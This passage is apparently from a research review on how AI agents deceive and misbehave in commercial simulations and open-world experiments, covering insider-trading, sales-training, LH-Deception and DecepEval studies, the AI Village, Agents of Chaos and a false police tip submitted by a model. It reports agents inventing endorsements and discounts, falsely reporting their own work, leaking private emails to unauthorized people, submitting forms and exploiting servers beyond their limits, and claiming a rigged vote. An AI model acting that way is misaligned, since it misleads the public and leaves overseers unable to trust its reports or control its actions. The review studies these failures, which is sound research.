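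Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. Under the harshest pressure, which Onyame and colleagues call "existential", teams with an ethical prompt traded, lied and kept lying in 80 percent of runs, compared with about 9 percent for single agents. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers divided the work. They had one team member pass on both public and private signals, which could have made the tip look like legitimate information.

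Onyame and colleagues also tried to reduce the lying they had measured. They trained the models on general examples of honesty, none involving insider trading, and used a smaller honest model to guide each model's answers during training. Sustained lying by teams fell from 62 to 15 percent of runs, while scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly changed little.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) disputes what the original demonstration proves. A machine that flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without aiming to mislead anyone. For a denial to count as deception in a stronger sense, it has to depend on whether it would fool someone.

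Shkolnikov tested this on two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, by changing whether Amy already knew about the tip. When she didn't know, the preference for hiding it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. This is fairly good evidence that the models' answers were sensitive to what Amy knew. But the effect depended heavily on the question's wording, and it shrank to 8 points in Gemma and 1 point in Qwen when the wording was negative.

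Shkolnikov also told the agent to maximize quarterly returns. In Gemma, this increased the preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip would protect the gains, and by 3 points when hiding it would forfeit them. The instruction seems to have encouraged concealment even when hiding the tip would reduce returns, which would be odd for an agent that was only trying to maximize them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

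### Training a model to sell

Petersson has worried that training agents to pursue goals makes them ruthless. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to win sales and checked whether the models became less honest.

Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics, based on real Amazon product descriptions. Twenty customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between the two pitches. One method trained the model on the winning pitches, and the other also trained it to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. For example, one trained model advertised a "silicone" watch case, although the description didn't mention silicone.

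| Model and training | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 1.27% |

El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3 percent increase in sales alongside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 percent is also a relative increase, from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches. With 1,024 test products, that is about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more in relative terms, but its sales barely improved, so there was hardly any sales gain that dishonesty could explain.

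In the same paper, El and Zou report larger effects outside sales. When they trained Qwen to write popular social media posts, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, but the same kind of training reduced Llama's share from 7.8 to 5.5 percent. Misalignment increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm they examined, which makes their general concern reasonable, but the sales experiment alone is weak support for it.

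Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that false claims were the reason. Training more models on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the effect of rewarding sales from the effect of any extra training.

### Scoring deception in long office jobs

The insider-trading scenario has one obvious lie to look for, but in longer jobs researchers have to decide which of hundreds of statements count as deception. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had an agent do 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup, from market research to a launch plan. A second model supervised the work and could ask for up to two revisions of each task. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report arrived within two weeks.

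When the job was over, a third model audited the entire history. For each exchange, it recorded whether the agent had deceived its supervisor, the type of deception (fabrication, concealment or evasion) and its severity on a scale from 0 to 4, and it had to cite evidence. Across 11 models, the share of exchanges it flagged ranged from 21 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 percent for an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3. The auditor found 7.1 percent more cases when it saw the whole history than when it judged only the step after each event.

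Some of those cases may be incompetence. A supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to cite its documents properly, and the agent claimed to have "internalized" the rule but kept getting it wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues see an intent to misrepresent, but an agent that mistakenly believed it had fixed its citations would say much the same thing.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, deal with this problem by giving the agent the relevant facts. If a tool reports that a file doesn't exist and the agent claims to have downloaded it, ignorance is a poor excuse. Every task also comes in two versions with the same facts and tools. The neutral version makes a routine request, and the "induced" version adds pressure, a reward, a gap in oversight or a conflict between goals. The main result is the difference between them:

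$$\Delta p = \frac{\text{deceptive induced runs} - \text{deceptive neutral runs}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

The 1,532 pairs cover areas that include finance, medicine, law and software. Claude Fable 5 judged the runs, and in a sample of 100 its verdicts agreed with those of human volunteers 97 percent of the time. The table gives deception rates for four of the nine models.

| Model | Using tools: neutral | Using tools: induced | Long jobs: neutral | Long jobs: induced |
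|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% | 54.8% | 3.1% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 23.8% | 80.6% | 21.7% | 99.5% |

Grok 4.5 was almost always honest in long jobs until someone gave it an incentive to be dishonest. A company that tested it only on routine work would have learned very little about how it behaves when it has such an incentive.

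Claude Opus 5's high neutral rate is harder to interpret. During the long jobs, new facts make earlier records wrong, so an agent that neglects to correct a record might count as deceptive without having planned to deceive. Some of the induced versions also come close to ordering the deception. In one, a department requires the agent to keep a claim assessment's original conclusion despite new evidence. As with Vending-Bench's instruction to do "whatever it takes", an agent that deceives in these versions may be following orders.

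In the tool-use tasks, rewards produced more deception than any other inducement in eight of the nine models, which is a reason to take the temptation of profit seriously. But under inducement, agents deceived about as often in finance and management (72.7 percent of runs) as in medicine (74.3 percent) and law (72.8 percent). The rate was 37.2 percent in software, where tests can expose a false claim. If these averages are a fair guide, how easily someone can check the work affects deception more than whether the work is commercial.

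### Design features that the shops lack

These experiments share three features that are rare in the real shops and in simulations scored on profit.

| Experiment | Stated rule or rival goal | Comparison | Definition of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal drift in trading | Emissions against profit | Runs without pressure or goal switching | Money in the wrong stocks |
| Inherited drift | The same, or insured against sickest patients | Runs with and without a takeover | Wrong stocks or wrong order of patients |
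| Insider trading | Ban on using private information | Different prompts, pressures and team sizes | Illegal trade, then a false report |
| Sales training | Product description that the pitch should match | The untrained model | False or misleading claim |
| LH-Deception | Honest reporting to a supervisor | Different levels of pressure, for two models | Deception flagged by the auditor |
| DecepEval | Facts supplied to the agent | Neutral version of each task | Misrepresentation of those facts |
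| Project Vend | Mainly to make a profit | None with only one thing changed | Mainly poor business decisions |

With a stated rule, researchers can separate misconduct from poor work. In the kiosk example, the split order counts as misconduct only because there was a $200 spending limit. A comparison shows whether a particular pressure matters. For instance, researchers can use DecepEval's neutral versions to attribute an increase in lying to a promised reward.

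Defining failure independently of profit matters most when misconduct is profitable. An illegal trade ahead of a merger is likely to be very profitable, so ranking agents by returns would reward it. In the emissions version of the trading experiment, the agents that drifted furthest would tend to earn the most, because polluting stocks grow several times as fast as clean ones.

The charge that commercial tasks steer research away from safety questions therefore applies much better to how the tasks are scored than to their commercial setting. Arike and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, a commercial benchmark, as a study of whether agents can pursue goals over long periods, and point out that such research hadn't examined goal drift. These safety researchers then filled that gap with another commercial simulation.

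Andon Labs could adopt some of these features and still keep its real customers. In its safety report, it already looked for misconduct separately from profit. It was running seven vending machines at once, so it could have given only some of the agents a written honesty rule, although with so few machines it could have detected only a large effect.

Even these experiments provide little evidence about shutdown. In the closest test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt partway through a run, changing the goal from profit to low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. But the researchers didn't send the agent a message about the change, so the models may have missed the correction rather than resisted it.

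### The cost in realism

These experiments use simplified situations to get clear answers. Real fund managers rarely face a strict choice between profit and emissions, and Arike and colleagues concede that few would meet such explicit and constant pressure to change course. Onyame and colleagues fixed everything their agents could know before the decision, so the agents could not seek advice or discover the tip for themselves. The customers in El and Zou's experiment never receive the product, so they can't return it or leave a bad review. In a real market, returns and bad reviews might discourage a seller from lying.

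Role-play is a more serious problem. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that a model in a fictional scenario may be playing a dishonest character without intending to mislead anyone. They compare simple forms of deception to a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. The dog causes a false belief but may not be thinking about its owner's beliefs. Finding out would require changing what the owner believes and seeing whether the dog's behavior changes. Shkolnikov's test with the well-informed manager does this for a model, and the model's behavior did change, though with qualifications.

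Models may also detect that the setting is artificial. Menon and colleagues found remarks about being tested in some transcripts. In DecepEval, Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7 percent of tool-use tasks with one inducement but 19.3 percent with all four, while its refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent. Safety warnings in many of its replies suggest that it detected the manipulation. Experimenters who add pressure to provoke misconduct may therefore underestimate it.

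These weaknesses matter less for comparisons than for forecasts. If both versions of a task are equally artificial, a large difference between them still shows that the inducement affected the agent. But the 62 percent rate for teams in the insider-trading scenario doesn't predict how often real trading agents will break the law. None of these simulations focuses on lies meant to please a customer, the most common kind of lie in Andon Labs' vending machines.

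The real shops can supply material for better experiments. For example, researchers could ask many copies of an agent for the nonexistent safety inspection report that Petersson requested, tell half of them that the machine will close without it, and count how many in each group admit that the report doesn't exist.

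## Open-world experiments with other kinds of task

If commercial tasks hide safety problems, field experiments with other goals should reveal problems that did not appear in the shops and markets. Several teams have put agents on the open internet, or in contact with real people, without telling them to make money. These agents misled people too, often in much the same ways as the shopkeeping agents. Some also leaked private data and obeyed strangers, probably more because of the access they had than because they had no profit goal.

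### The AI Village

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Each agent gets its own computer, internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. The operators set a new goal every one to four weeks. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals and 19 models in the first nine months. The agents raised money for charity, held an event in a park, ran a study with human volunteers and tried to reduce global poverty. Only one goal was to make a profit. For about three weeks in the summer of 2025, four agents competed to run the most profitable online merchandise store.

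That contest makes the Village the closest thing to a test of commercial framing within one system. The operators change the goal by posting a message in the chat and updating a reminder in the system prompt, as Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works*. The agents keep their computers, their memory and most of their tools. The memory is a file of notes that each agent adds to after about 40 actions.

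### Selling shirts and fighting poverty

Claude Opus 4 won the contest with a profit of $126 on 24 orders, according to AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet made $68, OpenAI's o3 made $39 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made $22.

These figures don't show how Opus promoted its store. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, a summary written by an AI model, describes more than 25 promotional articles, including some about a "mystery discount" of 38.5 percent. o3 tested Opus's checkout and published an article saying the discount did not exist, and Opus then presented that article as part of the mystery. Opus may have misread its sales data at first, as it misread its order count, but that hardly excuses continuing the promotion after o3's article.

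Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent marketing emails and set up pages on Instagram and Google, until a fan pointed out that it had done none of this. o3 tried to buy something from its own store just before the deadline, which would have been a tiny version of the sham sales in CoffeeBench. Still, the agents weren't ruthless, and they went on helping one another with technical problems after learning that they were rivals. (The AI-written summary needs some caution. It has o3 making no sales and Gemini never listing a product, but the official results credit them with eight orders and four.)

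In October 2025, the operators told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". The Claude agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and wrote to charities to promote it. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* traces how the agents' account of one reply changed. Heifer International, a development charity, politely turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received a rejection of its own and recorded it in its memory alongside Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of emails, Opus's claims grew until it wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

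The same thing happened with the next goal, to create a popular puzzle game. The agents told journalists that teachers used the game every day, and made up testimonials and user numbers. In two weeks they tried to send about 300 emails for the two projects, most of them containing false statements. They had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails arrived.

| Behavior | Merchandise contest | Other goals |
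|---|---|---|
| False claims to outsiders | An invented discount | Invented endorsements, users and testimonials |
| False reports of an agent's own work | Marketing that Sonnet 3.7 hadn't done | Opus 4's claim of more than 50 completed benchmark tests, of which it had done a fraction |
| Gaming the result | o3's attempt to order from its own store | Chess wins with the help of a chess program |
| Seeking influence unasked | None reported | o3's false vote count |
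| Neglecting the goal | None clear, though Gemini got stuck on its own misclicks | Weeks that o3 and GPT-5 spent on spreadsheets |

Removing the profit goal evidently didn't make the agents honest. Sonnet 3.7 is the best single comparison because it worked on both the store and the poverty tool. It made up marketing activity for the store, and it falsely wrote that Heifer had praised the poverty tool's potential for addiction recovery programs.

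The store, the tool and the game all required the agents to win over strangers, which may matter more than whether money is involved. When the operators later asked for "acts of kindness", the agents annoyed people with unsolicited thank-you emails, but Tekofsky reports no invented endorsements. Luna was also trying to win over strangers when it didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI.

o3's vote count is one of the few cases anywhere in these experiments of an agent seeking influence that nobody had offered it. While the agents were planning their park event, viewers asked for a vote on whether o3 should stay on as leader. o3 announced a result in its own favor without checking. Sonnet 3.7 counted the votes and found 9 of 13 against. o3 gave up the post, but later insisted that it owned a survey account belonging to Opus. The merchandise contest offered less scope for this, because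 each agent ran its own store and there was no joint project to lead. The difference therefore seems to come from cooperation, not from the lack of a profit motive.

The closest thing to goal drift is o3's bug logging. While assigned the research goal, o3 spent nearly all its time recording 26 supposed software bugs in spreadsheets, as Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots*. If a shopkeeping agent did that, its sales would fall and researchers would probably report it as bad management.

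The false emails and similar claims prompted AI Digest to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. It found 64 cases, about one in 1,700 summaries, in which an agent expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. This is a minimum, since an agent can mislead people without writing down a plan. Tekofsky doesn't break the 64 cases down by goal, so it's unclear whether the contest produced a disproportionate share.

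### Why the Village is only a rough comparison

Between the contest and the poverty project, AI Digest replaced Opus 4 with Opus 4.1 and added several newer models. It also closed the group chat to the public. Early in the contest, viewers had flooded the chat with fake market reports, and Gemini switched from its first design to a Japanese bear after reading that bears were in demand. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* places the closure shortly after this episode.

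The agents' memories are a bigger problem. During the contest, Gemini concluded that its computer was full of bugs, when it was mostly misclicking, and its memory carried this conclusion into later goals. Some of its behavior in research tasks may therefore result from its earlier experience running a shop.

Two runs with the same goal can have very different results. The agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 and $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) attributes the drop mainly to a smaller and less excited audience. A difference between one run with a commercial goal and one with a charitable goal is therefore weak evidence about how the type of goal affects results.

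The operators can also make a safety question the goal itself. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in which some agents had to sabotage a shared project without getting caught. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 managed it, both on their second try, while Sonnet 4.6 refused and GPT-5.1 forgot. Because the rules called for deception, the game measured the agents' capability to deceive more than their propensity to do so, although Sonnet 4.6's refusal is some evidence of its propensity. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports a side effect of the game that a shop might never have revealed. DeepSeek mistook untidy spacing in GPT-5's code for a coded message, and the group voted GPT-5 out.

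### Agents of Chaos

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents as personal assistants, with no business to run or score to maximize. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with them and tried to make them fail.

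Each agent had an owner but mostly did what anyone asked unless the request looked obviously harmful. One researcher, who had no authority over an agent named Ash, said time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash handed over records of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that researcher. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a Social Security number that appeared in an email. When the stranger asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number included.

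Ash also produced the clearest false report of success. A researcher told it a secret by email and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its entire email setup, after checking twice with the researcher but not with its owner. It then reported that the secret was gone, and anyone who read only that report would have recorded a success. But the owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, and had to reinstall the software. The false report may have been an honest mistake, since Ash had wiped everything it could see locally.

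One of Andon Labs' vending agents had the same weakness of obeying people without authority, and was fooled by customers posing as an employee. An agent with this weakness will give away whatever it controls, whether that is stock or the private data in a mailbox. Leaking private data is much more serious, but those vending agents had little comparable data to leak, so it doesn't follow that the profit goal was hiding this risk.

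Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples rather than measuring failure rates, and they describe five attempts that the agents resisted, such as a request for help with forging emails. Their experiment provides little evidence about long-term goals because the agents rarely acted unless somebody told them to, even when their instructions encouraged them to act unprompted. Faulty scheduling software may be part of the reason. Running a shop is a better task for studying long-term goals, since there is always something to restock or reprice.

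### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes misbehavior during tasks unrelated to business. The company sorts the cases into four groups, in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, or got around limits on their own web tool. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

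The police tip form became the best-known case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of the assignment as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 landed on a police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip in which it claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

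Haiku had nothing obvious to gain beyond completing the exercise, and may just have filled in the form the way a visitor might. That isn't deception by a strict definition, but it could still have misled a murder investigation.

Nobody noticed the tip for more than two months. The notification went to the police department's spam folder, and Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic had already done a much larger search after learning over the summer that Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

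The press focused on the tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Novaknown and Bot Mutiny all led with it, although the ability to run commands on somebody else's server is arguably more alarming. The tip concerned a murder, which leaves grieving relatives, and the police publicly called the delay in reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't name the organizations involved in the other cases, partly at their request.

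Like Haiku, Andon Labs' café agent, Mona, sent the police something it had made up, but only Mona had a profit goal. Both agents could submit official forms, and nobody stopped either submission.

Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works. Earlier, after the false emails, AI Digest began requiring its agents to get approval before they contact strangers. Both changes protect the public, but neither explains why the models made things up. Shop operators are therefore not the only ones who fix the immediate problem first.

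### Radio stations with a profit goal

Andon Labs' radio stations, known as Andon FM, fall between the two groups. According to Shimabukuro (2026), the core instruction was "Develop your own radio personality and turn a profit." Each agent bought songs, planned a schedule, took listeners' calls and managed the station's money.

The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports changes in the AI hosts' character that wouldn't show up directly in the stations' accounts. One host increasingly used corporate jargon. It went from saying the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" 80 times a day to 229, and the phrase appeared in 99 percent of its broadcasts for 84 days. Andon Labs called the result "unbearable to listen to". On another station, Grok read out parts of its internal reasoning, and later repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000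 times if it never paused. After Andon Labs switched the station to Grok 4.3 in May, only about 3 percent of the 5,404 messages it generated contained any speech.

It is doubtful whether this counts as goal drift, since a host can repeat itself and still be trying to make a profit. A host that keeps seeing its old scripts may just be copying them, as the agents in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation seemed to copy their past replies. The two 84-day spells may also have a common cause, such as a software change that ended both.

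The stations are evidence against the idea that a profit goal alone keeps observers from noticing anything else. Andon Labs noticed when the hosts' personalities deteriorated, because it had asked for a personality as well as a profit and the hosts' output was broadcast.

### Task, permissions, models or observers?

No published study appears to have given identical agents the same access and observers and changed only whether they worked for profit. Menon and colleagues came closest. In simulation, they moved their goal-drift test from a trading desk to a hospital, but they also had to change how they measured drift.

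For a cleaner test, the Village's operators could copy several agents along with their memories, tell half the copies to sell shirts for profit and the other half to sell the same shirts for charity, and count the false claims in each group. They would need about 200 independent messages per group to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, and more in practice, because an agent that has made one false claim tends to repeat it.

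So far, the task seems to affect what an agent lies about more than whether it lies. Differences between models look larger than differences between tasks. o3 claimed leadership or ownership under several goals, and the Claude agents exaggerated their success at selling, charity work and testing themselves. Tekofsky also found that models from late 2025 were more truthful than those from early 2025, though the kind of goal had not changed. How much harm follows depends most on the agents' permissions, as the leaked emails and the police tip show.

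It is harder to separate what observers looked for from the task, and here the charge against commercial experiments has the most support. Opus 4's false discount and the false claims about Heifer were much the same kind of statement. The AI-written summary of the contest calls the discount "particularly creative", and neither of Tekofsky's two reviews of the agents' conduct mentions it. The claims to charities, by contrast, helped prompt a search of 109,000 reasoning summaries and led to limits on outreach. This isn't a fair comparison of the two settings, because hundreds of emails to busy strangers are a bigger nuisance than a few silly articles. But people expect shops to exaggerate their offers, so they may not think to record the exaggeration as dishonesty.

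AI Digest has since given researchers access to more than a year of Village transcripts, so they could now apply the same definition of a false claim to both.

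## How benchmarks and funding shape what gets studied

Commercial tasks don't seem to make up a large share of the tests that researchers use for AI agents, as one would expect them to if they were steering the research. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the work that Americans do in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* They found that programming dominates the benchmarks and management barely appears.

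### Programming comes first

The comparison relies on O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities they involve. Wang and colleagues used it to build two classifications, one by field of work and one by skill. They used GPT-5 to match each of 10,288 sampled benchmark tasks to the fields and skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the tasks and agreed with its labels about 90 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then compared the number of benchmark tasks in each field with the number of people who work in it.

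Computer and mathematical jobs employ 7.6 percent of US workers, but agent benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in that field. An estimated 88 percent of management work and 70 percent of legal work is digital, so agents could in principle attempt much of it, yet these fields account for only 1.4 and 0.3 percent of the benchmark examples. The benchmarks also focus heavily on two skills, finding information and working with computers. They rarely require an agent to interact with people, which most jobs involve.

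The collection includes some commercial tasks, such as shopping online in WebShop and managing customer relations in CRMArena. None of the simulated businesses that followed Vending-Bench appears, but including them would hardly change the totals, because WebShop contributes 12,251 tasks while Vending-Bench is one very long job. Counting tasks therefore understates how much agent time the simulated businesses take up, and perhaps how much public attention they get. The team also looked only at benchmarks related to work, so the count doesn't establish whether commercial tasks outnumber safety tests. Commercial tasks don't dominate agent research as a whole, but they may dominate the much smaller set of experiments in which an agent works for weeks.

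Wang and colleagues attribute the focus on programming to "methodological convenience". Designers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. This may also help explain why profit scores are popular, since software can check a bank balance as easily as it can test code.

The shortage of tasks that involve other people also strengthens the case for commercial experiments, because an agent fixing code on its own has little opportunity to deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues advise designers to cover management and interaction with others. Following that advice would probably produce more simulated businesses.

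### Benchmarks priced in dollars

Commercial thinking can also shape benchmarks that don't simulate a shop. In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) object to choosing tasks for their economic value. Their examples are OpenAI's GDPval, which picks tasks that represent economically valuable work; the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects with known prices; and $OneMillion-Bench, which prices each task by the hours a senior expert would need and the market wage. In their view, all three measure which valuable work an agent can now do alone, and so treat AI as a replacement for workers.

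JobBench instead starts from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over each of their duties. It has 130 tasks in 35 occupations. For reporters, GDPval has an agent edit a story from already assembled sources. The reporters in the survey most wanted to hand over fact-checking, so a JobBench agent has to compare several years of water-quality data with federal guidance. Economic value still affected the design, because the team ranked the eligible occupations by total wages when choosing among them.

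JobBench changes who decides which tasks matter, but it still scores agents on how well they do the job, based on correct numbers, reasoning steps and professional judgments. The change does little to address the concern that profit scores hide deception unless the criteria also cover whether the agent reported its work honestly.

Some safety researchers also build benchmarks of commercial work. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, developed the Remote Labor Index with the data company Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects and scored agents on the share they completed at least as well as a professional, and on the value of those projects. They wanted self-contained, repeatable tests, so they excluded projects that required human interaction. The tests therefore include no clients, whom a struggling agent might mislead. The team's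 stated purpose was to help people track and prepare for automation. The paper does not show whether this work displaced research on safety questions such as deception.

### How a benchmark concentrates effort

Benchmarks can attract work simply because other researchers already use them. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, traced how machine learning researchers reused datasets between 2015 and 2020. For each of 133 research communities, such as those working on face recognition or image generation, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For $n$ datasets, where researchers use dataset $i$ a total of $x_i$ times, the version corrected for small samples is:

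$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1} \times \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n \sum_j x_j}$$

Suppose a community has four datasets and uses one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. Three pairs of datasets differ by 60 uses, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 360:

$$G_s = \frac{4}{3} \times \frac{360}{2 \times 4 \times 100} = 0.60$$

Koch and colleagues found the same median for 2020. Dataset use had become more concentrated since 2015, even after they adjusted for the size and age of each community, though the increase was smaller in language research. Datasets from 12 institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Researchers also often used datasets made for other purposes. Only about 7 percent of image-generation papers used datasets designed for image generation.

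Some concentration on a few datasets is healthy, because shared tests make results comparable and good datasets are expensive to build. Koch and colleagues suspect this concentration also lets a few powerful institutions shape the research agenda, but say they didn't test this.

Later work describes how benchmarks might influence what researchers study. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that when researchers need record scores to publish in the best places, improving a proven method is the safest choice. Koch and Peterson partly blame narrow benchmarks for the rapid decline of several older methods after deep learning took off around 2014. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites work arguing that a dominant benchmark favors methods that already suit its quirks. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI systems still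 can't keep learning over long periods partly because no strong benchmark tests that ability. If that is right, researchers may neglect goal stability for the same reason, but nobody has shown what they would have worked on with different benchmarks.

The teams that followed Vending-Bench mostly built their own simulated markets, so a Gini coefficient of dataset use would show little concentration. But their simulations shared a format, in which an agent runs a business and is scored on its final balance. To detect this, a researcher would have to count the kinds of score that papers report rather than the datasets they use.

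### Applying the "safetywashing" test to profit

Benchmarks can also mislead a field when they don't measure what their names suggest. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined whether safety benchmarks mostly measure general capability. If they do, a developer can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety, which is what the title refers to. The test has three steps:

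1. Collect many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The main analysis used 12 such tests and 26 chat models.
2. Combine these scores into one capability score, using the weighted sum along which the models differ most. A single sum captured about 71 percent of the variation.
3. Rank the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measure how closely the two rankings agree.

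The last step uses Spearman's correlation, which is 100 percent when two rankings are identical and −100 percent when one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues arranged every safety score so that higher meant safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
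| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Seeks less power in text adventures | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy and power-seeking, so general progress was not solving those problems, at least among the models tested.

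The same test would work on profit. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability, and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on profit. If $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

If the same models ranked 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 on honesty toward suppliers, the correlation would be 0.3. The honesty ranking would add information that knowledge tests don't provide, whereas the profit ranking would mostly repeat their results. A real study would need far more than five models.

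A high correlation wouldn't make profit useless as a safety measure, however. Ren and colleagues also tested a benchmark of knowledge that could help someone build weapons. They counted correct answers against a model, so the correlations with capability were strongly negative, between −81 and −88 percent, and no developer could use the benchmark to pass off a smarter model as a safer one. Andon Labs argues that profit shows how close agents are to acquiring resources by themselves. If so, a higher balance should also count as a sign of greater danger. It would be safetywashing for a developer to advertise that balance as proof that its agent could be trusted.

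*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' success on 40 simulated retail tasks with their results on three agent-safety benchmarks. Across 20 models, retail success had a correlation of 0.60 with scores on two knowledge tests. After adjusting for those scores, the researchers found no link between retail success and any of the safety benchmarks. They had so few models that they could easily have missed a moderate link, but the result does not support using commercial success as a stand-in for safety.

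In the same study, more knowledgeable models also tended to be more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behavior across 21 models. *PropensityBench* found only a weak correlation, about 0.10, between capability and safe behavior. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, notes that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability more than general improvement would predict.

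But a single safety score can mislead too. The benchmark R-Judge tests whether models can identify unsafe behavior in records of agents' actions. Wang, Han and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. The three safety benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models in different orders. A research team that ranked models by one of these scores instead of by profit would still have to read the logs.

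### What sponsors prefer to study

Evidence about funding comes mainly from health research. A search of three databases up to September 2017 found 36 studies of how industry sponsorship affects which questions researchers ask. Nineteen compared topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favor research on products, processes and activities that companies can sell. Seven used internal company documents, which revealed strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who generally knew that sponsors could influence their priorities.

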